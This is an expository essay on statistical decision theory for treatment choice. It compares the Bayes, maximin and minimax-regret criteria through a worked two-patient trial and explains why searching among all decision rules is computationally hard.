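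The size of the grid depends on how many numbers describe a state. *Evaluating the maximum regret of statistical treatment rules with sample data* (Litvin and Manski, 2021) presents a program for studies that did not randomize treatment. A state consists of five probabilities: the share of people who receive treatment a, the success rate of each treatment among those who received it, and the success rate each would have had among those who received the other. The artificial data depend only on the first three, but welfare depends on all five.

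If each probability can take the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the grid has 11⁵ = 161,051 states. At 10,000 simulated studies per state, scoring one rule takes 1.6 billion studies. Litvin and Manski also cover studies with an instrument, a variable that shifts which treatment people receive but is unrelated to how well the treatments would work for them. A state then has eleven probabilities, and the same spacing gives about 285 billion states. Their program lets users shrink the grid by imposing restrictions, such as requiring the share receiving treatment a to be between 0.05 and 0.9. Restricting the grid is safe only if the planner believes the restrictions.

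A grid search can underestimate maximum regret, because the worst state may fall between grid points. With steps of 0.1, the largest regret for the lenient rule is 0.108, at p = 0.2, slightly below the true 0.110. Simulation noise can cause an overestimate, because the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be one that came out too high. If 1,000 states all had a regret of 0.100, and independent simulations estimated each with a standard error of 0.001, the largest estimate would typically be about 0.103. A planner can reduce this overestimate by simulating the apparent worst state again with fresh draws.

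None of this uses real data. Computer scientists commonly judge a prediction method by fitting it to a training sample and checking its accuracy on a separate test sample. Manski objects that this shows how the method did once, whereas Wald's score averages over every sample that could have arisen. He also claims that a test sample can't yield lessons beyond the particular test. That seems too strong when the test sample is a random draw from the population of interest, since it then gives a fair estimate of how well the fitted method predicts in that population. Manski himself allows that statistical theory could handle cases where researchers understand how the samples arose. A test sample also has the advantage that it doesn't need the planner's list of states. But it can't show how the rule would have done with other training data, or in states other than the true one.

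### Averages and quantiles

Wald scored a rule in each state by its mean performance across samples, and almost everyone since has done the same. Manski and Tetenov suspect that this was partly habit, since statisticians of the time favoured the mean, and partly the influence of the axioms that John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and Leonard Savage gave for maximising expected utility. They see no compelling reason to use only the mean.

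One alternative to the mean is a quantile of welfare across samples. The 0.25-quantile, for example, separates the worst quarter of samples from the rest. Manski and Tetenov (2014), in *The Quantile Performance of Statistical Treatment Rules*, applied quantiles to choices between two treatments. For a chosen λ between 0 and 1, a rule's λ-quantile of welfare equals the welfare of the better treatment if the rule's error probability is below λ, and the welfare of the worse treatment otherwise. As the error probability rises, mean performance falls steadily, while quantile performance drops in a single step at λ.

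In the two-patient trial with λ = 0.25, the rule that follows the first patient has a perfect score of 0.5 at p = 0.24. At p = 0.25 its score drops to 0.25, as if it always adopted the new treatment.

A planner may have good reasons to look at a low quantile. Banks do something similar when they estimate how much they might lose on a bad day. A quantile also exists even when extreme outcomes make the mean infinite, and the planner only has to rank outcomes to use it, whereas the mean requires a numerical scale.

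But quantiles discard a lot of information. With λ = 0.5, following the first patient has zero quantile regret in every state, because it picks the worse treatment less than half the time whenever the treatments differ. A majority rule in a trial of 1,001 patients also has zero quantile regret in every state, yet its maximum mean regret is about 0.003, compared with 0.0625 for following the first patient. For λ above 0.5, Manski and Tetenov note that even a coin toss has zero quantile regret. For λ below 0.5, they prove that no rule that gives everybody the same treatment can have zero quantile regret in every state in problems like the two-patient trial, where p can take any value around the point at which the treatments are equal.

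A planner who makes many separate decisions has a reason to score rules by mean welfare, because total welfare will be close to the sum of the means. This argument is weaker when a single trial settles the treatment of all future patients. A planner who fears bad luck in that case can still use a mean, by averaging a function of welfare that gives extra weight to low values.

A separate literature applies quantiles to patients' outcomes, for example by choosing the treatment with the better median outcome. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) takes this approach. The welfare function there uses a quantile of outcomes across people, whereas Manski and Tetenov use a quantile of a rule's results across samples.

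Manski and Tetenov think that any summary the planner uses should respect stochastic dominance. This means that, in a given state, it should rank one rule above another if, for every level of welfare, the first is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level more likely. When there are two actions and everyone must get the same one, this standard eliminates the same rules as comparing mean welfare.

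In other problems the two can differ. Suppose a statistician has one noisy measurement of each of three unknown quantities and wants to estimate all three, with loss equal to the sum of the squared errors. The James–Stein estimator, which usually pulls the measurements towards zero, has a lower mean loss than the raw measurements in every state. Manski and Tetenov simulated both 100 million times with all three true values equal to zero. The James–Stein estimator did better over most of the range of losses but was more likely to produce losses above about 12. When all the measurements are very close to zero, its formula overshoots zero and gives estimates far on the other side. A modified version prevents this by stopping at zero, and they found no state in their simulations in which it failed to dominate the raw measurements stochastically.

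## Choosing a criterion for ranking rules

The expected welfare curves of admissible rules usually cross, so a planner who wants to rank the rules has to turn each curve into a single number. The standard options are the curve's average, its lowest point, or its largest shortfall from the best attainable welfare.

### The three criteria

The Bayes criterion requires a prior π over the states. The planner averages each rule's expected welfare over the states, using π as the weights, and picks the rule with the highest average:

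maximise over c(·): ∫ E_s{w[c(ψ), s]} dπ(s)

The maximin criterion needs no prior. It ranks a rule by its expected welfare in the state where it does worst:

maximise over c(·): min over s in S of E_s{w[c(ψ), s]}

Wald wrote in terms of loss, so his version minimises the maximum risk and goes by the name "minimax".

The minimax-regret criterion picks the rule with the smallest maximum regret:

minimise over c(·): max over s in S of ( max over d in C of w(d, s) − E_s{w[c(ψ), s]} )

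Wald concentrated on the Bayes and maximin criteria, and the statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. People sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin, but *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* notes that the two lead to the same choice only in special cases. The main case is when the best attainable welfare is the same in every state. Regret is then a constant minus expected welfare, so each rule's regret is highest in the state where its expected welfare is lowest. Estimation with squared-error loss meets this condition, because a statistician who knew the truth could always get a loss of zero.

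According to Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, Wald regarded problems of this kind as typical, which may explain why he never wrote about the difference. In conversation, Wald called regret Savage's invention and was tentatively sympathetic to it. Treatment choice is not such a problem. In the two-patient trial, the best attainable welfare is 0.5 if p is below 0.5, and p if p is above 0.5.

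### The criteria in the two-patient trial

The table shows how the five rules from the previous section score under each criterion. The Bayes column uses a uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Average welfare, uniform prior | Worst-case expected welfare | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Adopt if both recover (cautious) | 0.583 | 0.481 | 0.110 |
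| Adopt if the first recovers | 0.583 | 0.4375 | 0.0625 |
| Adopt if at least one recovers (lenient) | 0.583 | 0.390 | 0.110 |
| Always adopt | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Maximin picks "never adopt", the only rule that guarantees 0.5 whatever p is. Manski gives this result for trials of any size, so a maximin planner would keep the old treatment even if all 1,000 patients in a trial recovered.

With a uniform prior, the planner can make the Bayes choice separately for each data set by calculating the new treatment's expected success rate given that data. If n of the two patients recover, the expected rate is (1 + n)/4, which is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The planner should keep the old treatment after no recoveries, adopt the new one after two, and be indifferent after one. This indifference is why three rules in the table tie at 0.583. The planner could average only 0.5 without data and 0.625 by knowing p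 exactly, so data from two patients provide two-thirds of the benefit of knowing p.

Under minimax regret, the best choice is to follow the first patient, or to use the equivalent rule that tosses a coin after a single recovery. No rule of any kind has a maximum regret below 0.0625.

### Savage's objection to maximin

Wald claimed only that his minimax rule was a reasonable solution when a prior does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. Savage replied in 1951, in a passage that Manski quotes, that the criterion is "ultrapessimistic" and can lead to the absurd conclusion that "no amount of relevant experimentation" should change what a person does. The two-patient trial is an example.

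Savage later illustrated the charge with a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it lowers welfare by 1 unit in either case. Using it lowers welfare by 10 units if it is defective, because the user gets hurt, and raises welfare by 1 unit if it is sound. Suppose a free test gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time. If the ladder is defective, a person who follows the test has an expected welfare of 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−10) = −1.45. Always replacing the ladder gives −1, so a person using maximin would ignore the test. A more accurate test would not help unless it never passed a defective ladder.

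Ranking the rules by maximum regret gives a different result. If the ladder is sound, replacing it falls 2 units short of the best choice, and if it is defective, using it falls 9 units short. Following the test therefore has a regret of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 if the ladder is defective and 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 if it is sound. Its maximum regret is 0.45, compared with 2 for always replacing the ladder.

Maximin suits a planner who has promised that nobody will do worse on average than under the old treatment. Most planners who worry about harm want something weaker, which they can get by giving harm more weight in the welfare function. They will then demand stronger evidence before adopting a treatment, but will still respond to evidence.

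Minimax regret can lead a planner to ignore data too. Manski describes a result by the econometrician Jörg Stoye about trials that record a continuous characteristic of each patient, such as exact body weight. If the planner assumes nothing about how the effect of treatment varies with weight, the planner can learn nothing from a trial patient about a future patient of a slightly different weight, and a planner using minimax regret ignores the trial. The same holds for the Bayes criterion under a certain unfavourable prior. The absurd result arises here because the state space allows neighbouring weights to have unrelated success rates, and the remedy is to exclude such states.

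### Defending a prior

The Bayes criterion is appealing when the planner has good grounds for a prior, such as records of how often similar drugs have succeeded. It uses everything the planner knows and gives little weight to states the planner considers very unlikely. Without such grounds, it is unclear what the planner should do.

One suggestion is to use a default prior that expresses ignorance, but the natural candidate, the uniform prior, is uniform only for one way of describing the unknown. A planner who knows nothing about p also knows nothing about p², the probability that two patients both recover. A uniform prior on p² gives p a density of 2p, which favours high values. The expected success rate after n recoveries is then (2 + n)/5, or 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the planner should adopt after a single recovery. A uniform prior on (1 − p)², the probability that neither recovers, gives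 (1 + n)/5, or 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so the planner should adopt only after two. Together with the uniform prior on p, these priors give three different answers after one recovery. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) has a similar example, in which an investor gives equal weight to every listed state and then changes investments on learning that there is no life on Mars.

Bayesians reply that a planner can't avoid choosing a prior by refusing to name one. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms acts as if they had a prior and maximised average utility under it. By a related theorem, someone whose betting preferences fit no probability distribution can accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. On this view, a planner who uses maximin either has a very pessimistic prior or is inconsistent.

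In *A Note on Metastatistics*, Lecam (1977) accepted that such inconsistent preferences have "rather disagreeable properties" but thought this had few consequences for statistics. Real people compare only some of the possible bets, and many priors usually fit the comparisons they do make. Savage's theorem singles out one prior by assuming that the person can compare all bets. Lecam also objected that the theory treats all uncertainty alike. Someone may give two events equal probability either because a roulette wheel makes them equally likely or because they have no idea about either, and the theory does not distinguish these cases.

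Bayesians have a better argument when worst-case criteria leave out something the planner knows. In the early 1950s, Savage imagined being offered an even-money bet that internal combustion engines would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Taking the bet does one unit worse than the best choice if the engines survive, and refusing it does one unit worse if they don't. The minimax-regret rule is therefore to toss a coin, although almost anyone at the time would have refused the bet. Removing obsolescence from the state space would fix this, but only by treating an unlikely event as impossible.

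Some Bayesians, including the textbook author James Berger, also hold that results which never occurred should not matter. Manski answers that a planner deciding how many patients to recruit has no data to condition on and has to consider all the results each design might produce. Berger recognised this in his chapter on choosing experiments.

### Sets of priors

A planner who has some idea which states are likely but can't settle on a single prior can write down a set of priors and rank each rule by its lowest average welfare over the set. Statisticians call this Γ-maximin, where Γ is the set of priors, and economists call it maxmin expected utility. Γ-minimax regret instead ranks each rule by its largest average regret over the set. If the set contains every possible prior, the two criteria become ordinary maximin and minimax regret, and with a single prior both become the Bayes criterion.

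Suppose the planner in the two-patient trial accepts the priors with densities 2p and 2(1 − p), and all mixtures of the two. Mixing the two equally gives the uniform prior.

| Rule | Average welfare, density 2p | Average welfare, density 2(1 − p) | Largest average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.208 |
| Cautious | 0.65 | 0.517 | 0.058 |
| Adopt if the first recovers | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.042 |
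| Lenient | 0.683 | 0.483 | 0.058 |
| Always adopt | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.208 |

Γ-maximin picks the cautious rule because its lowest average, 0.517, is the highest of any rule considered. A planner using this criterion still guards against the least favorable prior in the set, but responds to the trial because no prior in the set concentrates on the values of p where adopting does harm. Γ-minimax regret picks the rule that follows the first patient's outcome.

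Sets of priors also fit choices that a single prior cannot. *The Behavioral Implications of Statistical Decision Theory* (Furtado, 2022) retells an example by Daniel Ellsberg in which an urn contains 30 blue balls and 60 that are green or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on blue than on green, but also on "green or yellow" than on "blue or yellow". Under a single prior, the first preference requires green to be less likely than blue, and the second requires it to be more likely. A person who judges each bet by its worst possible mix of green and yellow makes both choices, because the chance of winning is known to be 1/3 for blue and 2/3 for "green or yellow", while green could have no chance. Researchers still dispute whether this shows that the axioms behind a single prior are too strict or that people make mistakes.

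The priors may also belong to different people. For a group that must act together, Savage proposed minimising the largest loss that any member expects, by that member's own probabilities. In his example, Peter is sure that 55 per cent of voters favour a proposal and Paul is sure that 55 per cent oppose it. They must place one joint bet on which side has the majority, and can first look at a random sample of 1,001 ballots. Both can agree in advance to bet on the side with more ballots in the sample, because each thinks there is only about a 0.0008 chance that the sample majority will be wrong. Savage compared the group's problem to that of a scientist writing for colleagues who disagree. He conceded that the method is undemocratic, since an opinion counts the same whether one member or fifty hold it, and that members could gain by misreporting their opinions.

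### Regret depends on what else is available

A rule's regret depends on the best action available, so adding an action can change how minimax regret ranks the others. Suppose a planner has to give everyone the same drug, there are two states, and there are no data. The cure rates, in per cent, are:

| Drug | State 1 | State 2 | Maximum regret without Z | Maximum regret with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
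| X | 70 | 40 | 15 | 40 |
| Y | 50 | 55 | 20 | 25 |
| Z | 10 | 80 | – | 60 |

If only X and Y are available, minimax regret picks X. Once Z is available too, it picks Y, although Z itself comes last.

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this in 1954 because he thought the presence of an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the rest, a principle economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Savage compared a violation to a customer who switches to duck on learning that the butcher also has geese. But an added option can change the regret of the others only if it is strictly the best in some state, as Z is in state 2. Adding Z does change the problem, because a planner who chooses X now risks missing 40 cures per hundred patients.

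Savage defended minimax regret by saying that it is a rule of thumb and that nobody claims it finds the best act. He also thought the reversal quite natural for a group. For example, a banquet committee about to agree on chicken might hear that goose is available and compromise on duck. Manski argues that violating the principle is harmless unless it lowers welfare, and points out that a unique minimax-regret choice is never dominated. In *Partial Prescriptions for Decisions with Partial Knowledge*, he also argues that a planner faces one actual choice set and has no reason to care about consistency across hypothetical ones.

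That reply works well if circumstances fix the choice set, but less well if interested parties can add to it. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) warns that firms can manipulate minimax regret when a planner chooses among the projects they propose. In the drug example, the maker of Y would gain by submitting Z, even if it had no hope of selling Z. Such a planner should decide which options are serious before calculating regrets, and should check whether removing a losing option changes the winner.

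### What the axioms commit a planner to

One can also compare the criteria by the general principles each obeys. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) is an early example, and later work extends this approach to rules that use data.

Furtado starts from basic requirements, such as preferring a rule that does better in every state, and derives the Bayes criterion by adding one main axiom, mixture independence. Under this axiom, a planner who prefers one rule to another must keep that preference when each is mixed with the same third rule by the same coin toss. A planner who ranks rules by their worst average over a set of priors obeys this only when the third rule has the same expected welfare in every state. For that planner, a coin toss between two equally good rules is also at least as good as either rule. Furtado then gets ordinary maximin by adding a symmetry axiom, which requires the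 planner to treat all events as equally plausible. In the trial, this means treating "p is below 0.001" as no less plausible than "p is between 0.4 and 0.9", which few planners believe about a drug that has reached human trials.

Minimax regret does not fit this scheme, because its ranking of rules depends on which rules are available. Stoye (2011) therefore compares the choices each criterion makes, and finds that minimax regret satisfies an independence axiom that maximin violates. The axiom requires that a choice between two options stay the same when a chance event may replace either one with the same third option. Suppose a risky treatment cures everyone in state 1 and nobody in state 2, while a safe one cures 40 per cent in both. Maximin picks the safe treatment. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the planner's choice takes effect or is replaced by a third treatment, which cures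 nobody in state 1 and everyone in state 2. The risky treatment now gives an expected cure rate of 50 per cent in both states, and the safe one gives 20 per cent in state 1 and 70 per cent in state 2. Maximin switches to the risky treatment, although the planner's choice matters only if the coin toss lets it take effect. Minimax regret picks the risky treatment both times, because the third treatment adds the same amount to both options in each state and the coin toss halves every regret.

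A planner therefore has to give something up. Maximin violates independence, and minimax regret makes the ranking depend on the available options. The Bayes criterion avoids both problems but needs a prior. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* argues from its own axioms for Leonid Hurwicz's criterion, which ranks options by a weighted average of their worst and best results. Among the five rules in the trial, it favours the cautious rule unless the weight on the worst result is above about 0.96. It ignores all results between the worst and the best, which is a serious drawback when the extremes are as unlikely as p = 1.

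Minimax regret also requires the planner to stick to the rule after seeing the data. Suppose both patients recover, and the planner recalculates maximum regret over all the states that remain possible. Every p above 0 is still possible, so keeping and adopting each have a maximum regret of about 0.5, and the planner would toss a coin. Under the rule chosen beforehand, the planner would adopt. The recalculation goes wrong because it leaves out how improbable two recoveries are when p is low. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives axioms for a version of minimax regret that avoids such conflicts.

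### Choosing in practice

In a large trial with an ordinary random sample, the choice between the Bayes criterion and minimax regret often matters little. With 100 patients, the uniform prior and the priors with densities 2p and 2(1 − p) all lead to the same action unless exactly 50 patients recover. The minimax-regret rule is also close to adopting when more than half recover, whereas the maximin rule is still never to adopt.

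The choice of criterion matters much more when the data leave something important unknown. In the earlier example, the trial admits only patients under 65, but half of future patients are older. Suppose the planner has learned that the new treatment cures 60 per cent of younger patients, and must choose one treatment for everyone. Adopting the new treatment is then worth between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on the older patients' cure rate q, while keeping the old one is worth 0.5. With a uniform prior for q, adopting is worth 0.55 on average, so the planner adopts. With a prior density of 2(1 − q), it is worth about 0.467, so the planner keeps the old treatment. The planner also keeps it under maximin, but adopts under minimax regret, because adopting falls short of the better option by at most 0.2, while keeping can fall short by up to 0.3.

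A planner who uses the Bayes criterion should therefore repeat the calculation with other priors that a reasonable colleague might hold. If the action changes, the planner should report that it depends on the prior. The planner should also check whether any possible data would change the action. For example, a planner whose prior rules out every p above 0.5 will never adopt the treatment, however many patients recover. Savage's complaint about maximin therefore applies equally to a dogmatic prior.

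Anyone using minimax regret needs to check which state produces the maximum regret. Savage gives an example in which a statistician estimates an unknown proportion p from a sample of 100,000 and wants a small squared error. Maximin and minimax regret both select an estimate that pulls the sample proportion slightly towards one half. This reduces the mean squared error by about 0.6 per cent if p is exactly 0.5. But the plain sample proportion does better whenever p is outside the range from about 0.46 to 0.54, and at p = 0.9 its mean squared error is only 36 per cent as large. Unless the statistician has reason to think p is very close to one half, the tiny gain there does not justify the much larger loss of accuracy possible elsewhere.

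Savage thought minimax regret most acceptable when the maximum regret is small compared with what other serious options could lose. The planner can then tell any critic how much the choice could lose at most, whatever the critic believes about the states. His view of it became less favourable over time, and in a preface written in 1971 he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

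A planner can also use one criterion to break ties left by another. With the uniform prior, the cautious rule, the lenient rule and the rule that tosses a coin after a single recovery all have an average welfare of 0.583. Choosing the coin-toss rule cuts maximum regret from 0.110 to 0.0625.

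## Why it is hard to search among all rules

Once a planner has chosen a criterion, they must search for the rule that does best under it. With two patients, the planner can score all 16 deterministic rules and choose the best, but this method becomes impractical for even slightly larger trials.

### How many rules there are

A deterministic rule picks one action for each possible data set, and the choice for one data set doesn't limit the choice for another. The number of rules is therefore the number of actions raised to the power of the number of data sets. A trial with n patients has 2ⁿ possible records of who recovered, so a planner who can either keep the current treatment or adopt the new one has 2 to the power 2ⁿ rules.

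| Patients | Possible records | Deterministic rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

Each extra patient squares the number of rules. A computer scoring a billion billion rules per second since the universe began would have scored about 4 × 10³⁵ by now. The planner can shorten the list by ignoring the order of the results, which leaves 2,048 rules for ten patients. But larger trials and richer data soon make even this list too long to search.

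A randomised rule for two patients takes four numbers to describe, one for the probability of adopting after each of the four possible records. With ten patients, it takes 1,024. If the trial measures something continuous, such as blood pressure, a rule must give an action for every possible set of readings, and no finite list of numbers can describe every such rule. Mathematicians call this set of rules infinite-dimensional.

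However, the size of a set is a poor guide to how hard it is to find its best member. Suppose a shopper needs 1,024 items and two shops sell all of them. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to divide the purchases, but the shopper can find the cheapest with 1,024 comparisons, by checking which shop has the lower price for each item. This works because the price of one item doesn't depend on where the shopper buys the others. If one shop took 10 per cent off orders above a certain total, the shopper could no longer decide item by item.

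### The Bayes problem splits into small choices

Under the Bayes criterion, the planner is in the position of the shopper without the discount. The planner wants to maximise expected welfare averaged over the prior π:

∫ Σ_ψ w[c(ψ), s] Q_s(ψ) dπ(s)

Here the sum runs over the data sets and the integral over the states. Fubini's theorem, a result about changing the order of sums and integrals, lets the planner swap the two under mild conditions, for instance if welfare is bounded:

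Σ_ψ ∫ w[c(ψ), s] Q_s(ψ) dπ(s)

Each term of this sum contains only one of the rule's actions, the action c(ψ) for that data set, so the planner can maximise the terms one at a time.

In the two-patient trial with a uniform prior, switching from "keep" to "adopt" after a given record ψ changes average welfare by ∫ (p − 0.5) Q_p(ψ) dp. This change is −1/12 if neither patient recovers, 0 for each record with a single recovery, and 1/12 if both recover. A rule's average welfare is 0.5 plus the changes for the records after which it adopts, so we can calculate the average welfare of all 16 rules from these four numbers. The highest possible average welfare is 0.5 + 1/12, or about 0.583.

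Dividing a term by the overall probability of its data set turns the weights on the states into the posterior, the prior updated by the data. The division doesn't change which action is best, so the planner should choose the action with the highest expected welfare under the posterior. After n recoveries among ten patients, a uniform prior gives the new treatment an expected success rate of (1 + n)/12. The planner should adopt the new treatment after six or more recoveries, keep the current one after four or fewer, and may do either after five. The planner can therefore find the best of the 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ rules by comparing two actions for each of the 1,024 records.

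A planner who waits for the data needs to make only one of those comparisons, for the record that occurs, so continuous data are no obstacle in principle. The posterior can still be hard to calculate when a state has many dimensions. Manski adds that even writing down a prior is mathematically delicate when the state space is infinite-dimensional. These difficulties come from the states and would remain even if the planner had only a few rules to choose from.

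### Why worst-case criteria do not split

Under minimax regret, the planner adds up each record's contribution to regret for a given p, then looks for the p that makes the total largest. That worst p depends on the whole rule. It is near 0.77 for the cautious rule and near 0.23 for the lenient one.

Suppose a rule adopts after two recoveries and keeps after none, and the planner has to settle what it does after a single recovery. There are four possibilities, with these maximum regrets:

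| | Keep if only the first recovers | Adopt if only the first recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep if only the second recovers | 0.110 | 0.0625 |
| Adopt if only the second recovers | 0.0625 | 0.110 |

The right action when only the first patient recovers depends on what the rule would do if only the second did, although the two results can't both happen. A rule that adopts in neither case adopts too rarely and does badly when p is high, so adopting in one of them is an improvement. But if the rule already adopts in one case, adopting in the other as well makes it adopt too often. For a Bayes planner, the right action after one result doesn't depend on the rest of the rule. With the prior density 2p, for example, adopting when only the first patient recovers always adds 1/60 to average welfare.

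The planner might try to split the problem by record, taking the worst case for each one separately. If only the first patient recovers, adopting contributes most to regret when p is about 0.21, and keeping contributes most when p is about 0.79. Both contributions are about 0.048, so this method gives no reason to prefer either action. Adding up the worst cases gives about 0.133 for each of the four rules in the table. This total is too high because it uses a different p for each record, but a real trial has only one p.

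Maximin couples the actions in the same way, although in this trial its solution, never adopting, is easy to see without a search.

In many problems, a planner can recover the split by finding a least favourable prior, the distribution over states under which even the best rule does worst on average. A minimax-regret rule is then also a Bayes rule for that prior. But the planner has to search for the prior, and finding it may not settle which rule to choose. In the two-patient trial, the least favourable prior for regret puts probability one half on p = 0.25 and one half on p = 0.75. All four rules in the table are equally good under this prior, including the two with a maximum regret of 0.110. *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a related problem, in which the best response to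 a nearly least favourable prior is not even approximately minimax.

### Fewer rules can mean a harder search

The Bayes split works only if the planner is free to choose any action after any data set. It can fail when restrictions link the actions chosen after different data sets.

Suppose a trial has ten patients, the planner uses a uniform prior, and a regulator limits Type I errors. If the new treatment is exactly as good as the old one, the probability of adopting it must not exceed 5 per cent. When p is 0.5, all 1,024 possible records are equally likely, so a deterministic rule may adopt after at most 51 of them. Without the limit, the planner would adopt after all 386 records with six or more recoveries.

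The planner should now give the 51 places to the records after which adopting the new treatment adds most to average welfare. The one record with ten recoveries and the ten records with nine take 11 places, which leaves 40 for the 45 records with eight. After the other five, the planner has to keep the old treatment, even though the evidence is equally strong and the new treatment's expected success rate is 0.75. The planner can no longer decide what to do after one of these records without knowing what the rule does after the others.

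The regulator's limit removed a huge number of rules but made the search harder. The planner can still solve this case by ranking the records, because each one uses the same share of the limit. If the shares differed, the planner would have to find the most valuable set of records that fits within the limit, which can be much harder.

A restriction that applies to each data set separately does not make the search harder. If the regulator forbids adoption whenever a trial patient dies, the planner drops that action from the comparisons for those records. Very tight restrictions can make the search easy again. There are only twelve rules of the form "adopt if at least k of the ten recover", so a planner can score them all under any criterion.

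Manski points out that choosing under the posterior solves Wald's Bayes problem when the set of rules is unrestricted, but that the two approaches may lead to different choices when it is restricted. He mentions research on treatment choice by Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov, and by Susan Athey and Stefan Wager, who limit the feasible rules in advance.

### Three nested operations

Manski breaks the calculation behind each criterion into three nested operations. The inner operation averages welfare over the data, for a given rule and state. The middle one takes the average or the worst case over the states, for a given rule, and the outer one finds the best rule. In the ten-patient trial, a planner who did all this by brute force would face the following work:

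| Operation | Ten-patient trial | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the data | 1,024 records | The cost of applying the rule to a data set |
| Average or worst case over the states | 101 values of p, in steps of 0.01 | The number of unknowns in a state |
| Best over the rules | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ rules | The number of possible data sets |

Averaging over the data is usually the step that takes the least computation, because a simulation needs about as many artificial data sets for a thousand patients as for ten. It takes longer if the rule itself is slow. If a rule takes one second to fit a model, running it on 10,000 artificial data sets takes almost three hours, and that covers only one state.

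The middle operation requires more computation when there are more unknowns, as in Litvin and Manski's grids for studies that did not randomise treatment. Manski had to cover 25⁴ = 390,625 states to compare two rules for such studies, even with the share of people receiving each treatment held fixed. A program can avoid most of this work by reusing samples, because only two of the four remaining unknowns affect the data, but other problems may not allow a similar shortcut.

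This step is usually easier under the Bayes criterion. A planner with a prior can draw states at random from it, and the average stabilizes as the number of draws grows. But the worst state may lie in a small region that random draws miss. Brown (2000) notes in *An Essay on Statistical Decision Theory* that simulation covers only particular states, and that there are usually too many states of interest to cover them all. He could use simulations to convince a colleague that one procedure was better than another, but could rarely, if ever, prove it.

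The structure of a problem can make the search over states easy even if the state space is infinite-dimensional. *Towards Machine Wald* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2018) gives an example. Suppose a quantity lies between 0 and 1 and its average is at most 0.2, but nothing else is known about its distribution, and we want the largest possible probability that the quantity is at least 0.8. Infinitely many distributions fit this description. In the worst case, the quantity equals 0.8 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise, because any other arrangement uses up some of the permitted average without making high values more likely. The largest probability is therefore 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and this short calculation replaces a search over all the distributions.

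Under the Bayes criterion, the planner can avoid the search over rules that looks hopeless in the table. Each data set contributes its own term to the sum being minimized, so the planner can choose the best action for each data set separately, without comparing whole rules. Under a worst-case criterion, the planner generally can't separate the choices this way, because the worst state depends on the whole rule.

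Manski wrote in 2019 that he did not expect anyone to find a practical general method for all three operations soon. Haavelmo had already warned in 1944, when he recommended Wald's approach to economists, that using it would involve "considerable mathematical problems and heavy algebra".

### What NP-hardness does and does not imply

Aradillas Fernández and colleagues state the difficulty more formally, citing Du and Pardalos (1995) for the result that finding a minimax solution is NP-hard in general. Roughly, a problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give fast methods for a large family of difficult problems, including many in scheduling and routing. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Most computer scientists doubt that such methods exist for these problems.

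A small example shows how the difficulty arises. Suppose there are two states, one in which "keep" is right and one in which "adopt" is right, and a mistake in either lowers welfare by one unit. The data are uninformative, so each data set has the same probability in both states. If keeping is right, a deterministic rule's regret is the total probability of the data sets after which it adopts. If adopting is right, its regret is the total probability of the remaining data sets. To minimise the larger of these two regrets, the planner has to divide the data sets into two groups whose total probabilities are as equal as possible.

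The probabilities 0.31, 0.27, 0.19, 0.14 and 0.09 divide evenly if 0.31 and 0.19 go in one group and the rest in the other. The natural shortcut of going down the list and adding each number to the lighter group gives 0.54 and 0.46. Dividing a list of numbers as evenly as possible is called the partition problem, and it is NP-hard. So finding a deterministic rule that minimizes maximum regret can be NP-hard even with two actions and two states.

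A planner who may toss a coin can solve the same problem instantly by ignoring the data and adopting with probability one half. Randomisation helps more generally because a rule's regret in each state is a linear function of its adoption probabilities. Maximum regret is then a convex function of those probabilities, so it has no false low points where a step-by-step search could get stuck. In the two-patient trial, choosing between the cautious and lenient rules by a coin toss gives a smaller maximum regret than using either rule alone. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues use this convexity to approximate minimax solutions with an iterative algorithm when the planner randomises over a finite menu of rules.

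Even with convexity, the planner has to find the worst state to tell whether a change of rule is an improvement. Regret can have many peaks as a function of the state, and finding the highest peak of a function of many variables is NP-hard in general. The search also gets harder with each additional patient, because the number of adoption probabilities doubles.

NP-hardness also describes a whole class of problems, so it doesn't show that one trial with a particular sample size is hard to solve. Most real problems have structure that the hardest cases lack. NP-hardness here concerns finding an exact solution, but a planner may be content with a rule that comes close. In the partition example, the shortcut's maximum regret was within 0.04 of the best possible.

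### Rules that also say when to stop

So far, the planner has received a data set of fixed size. Wald's 1950 book defined a decision function more broadly. In a 1951 review of the book, the statistician Herbert Robbins explained that the function covers both the sampling and the final decision, and that its risk includes the cost of sampling.

Wald had met this kind of problem during the war. Coleman, in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, describes how the US Navy compared two projectile designs by firing them in pairs. The standard method fixed the number of rounds in advance, for example at 1,000. A Navy captain objected that an experienced officer might see the answer after a few hundred. The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Allen Wallis could not work out how to use this, and passed the problem to Wald.

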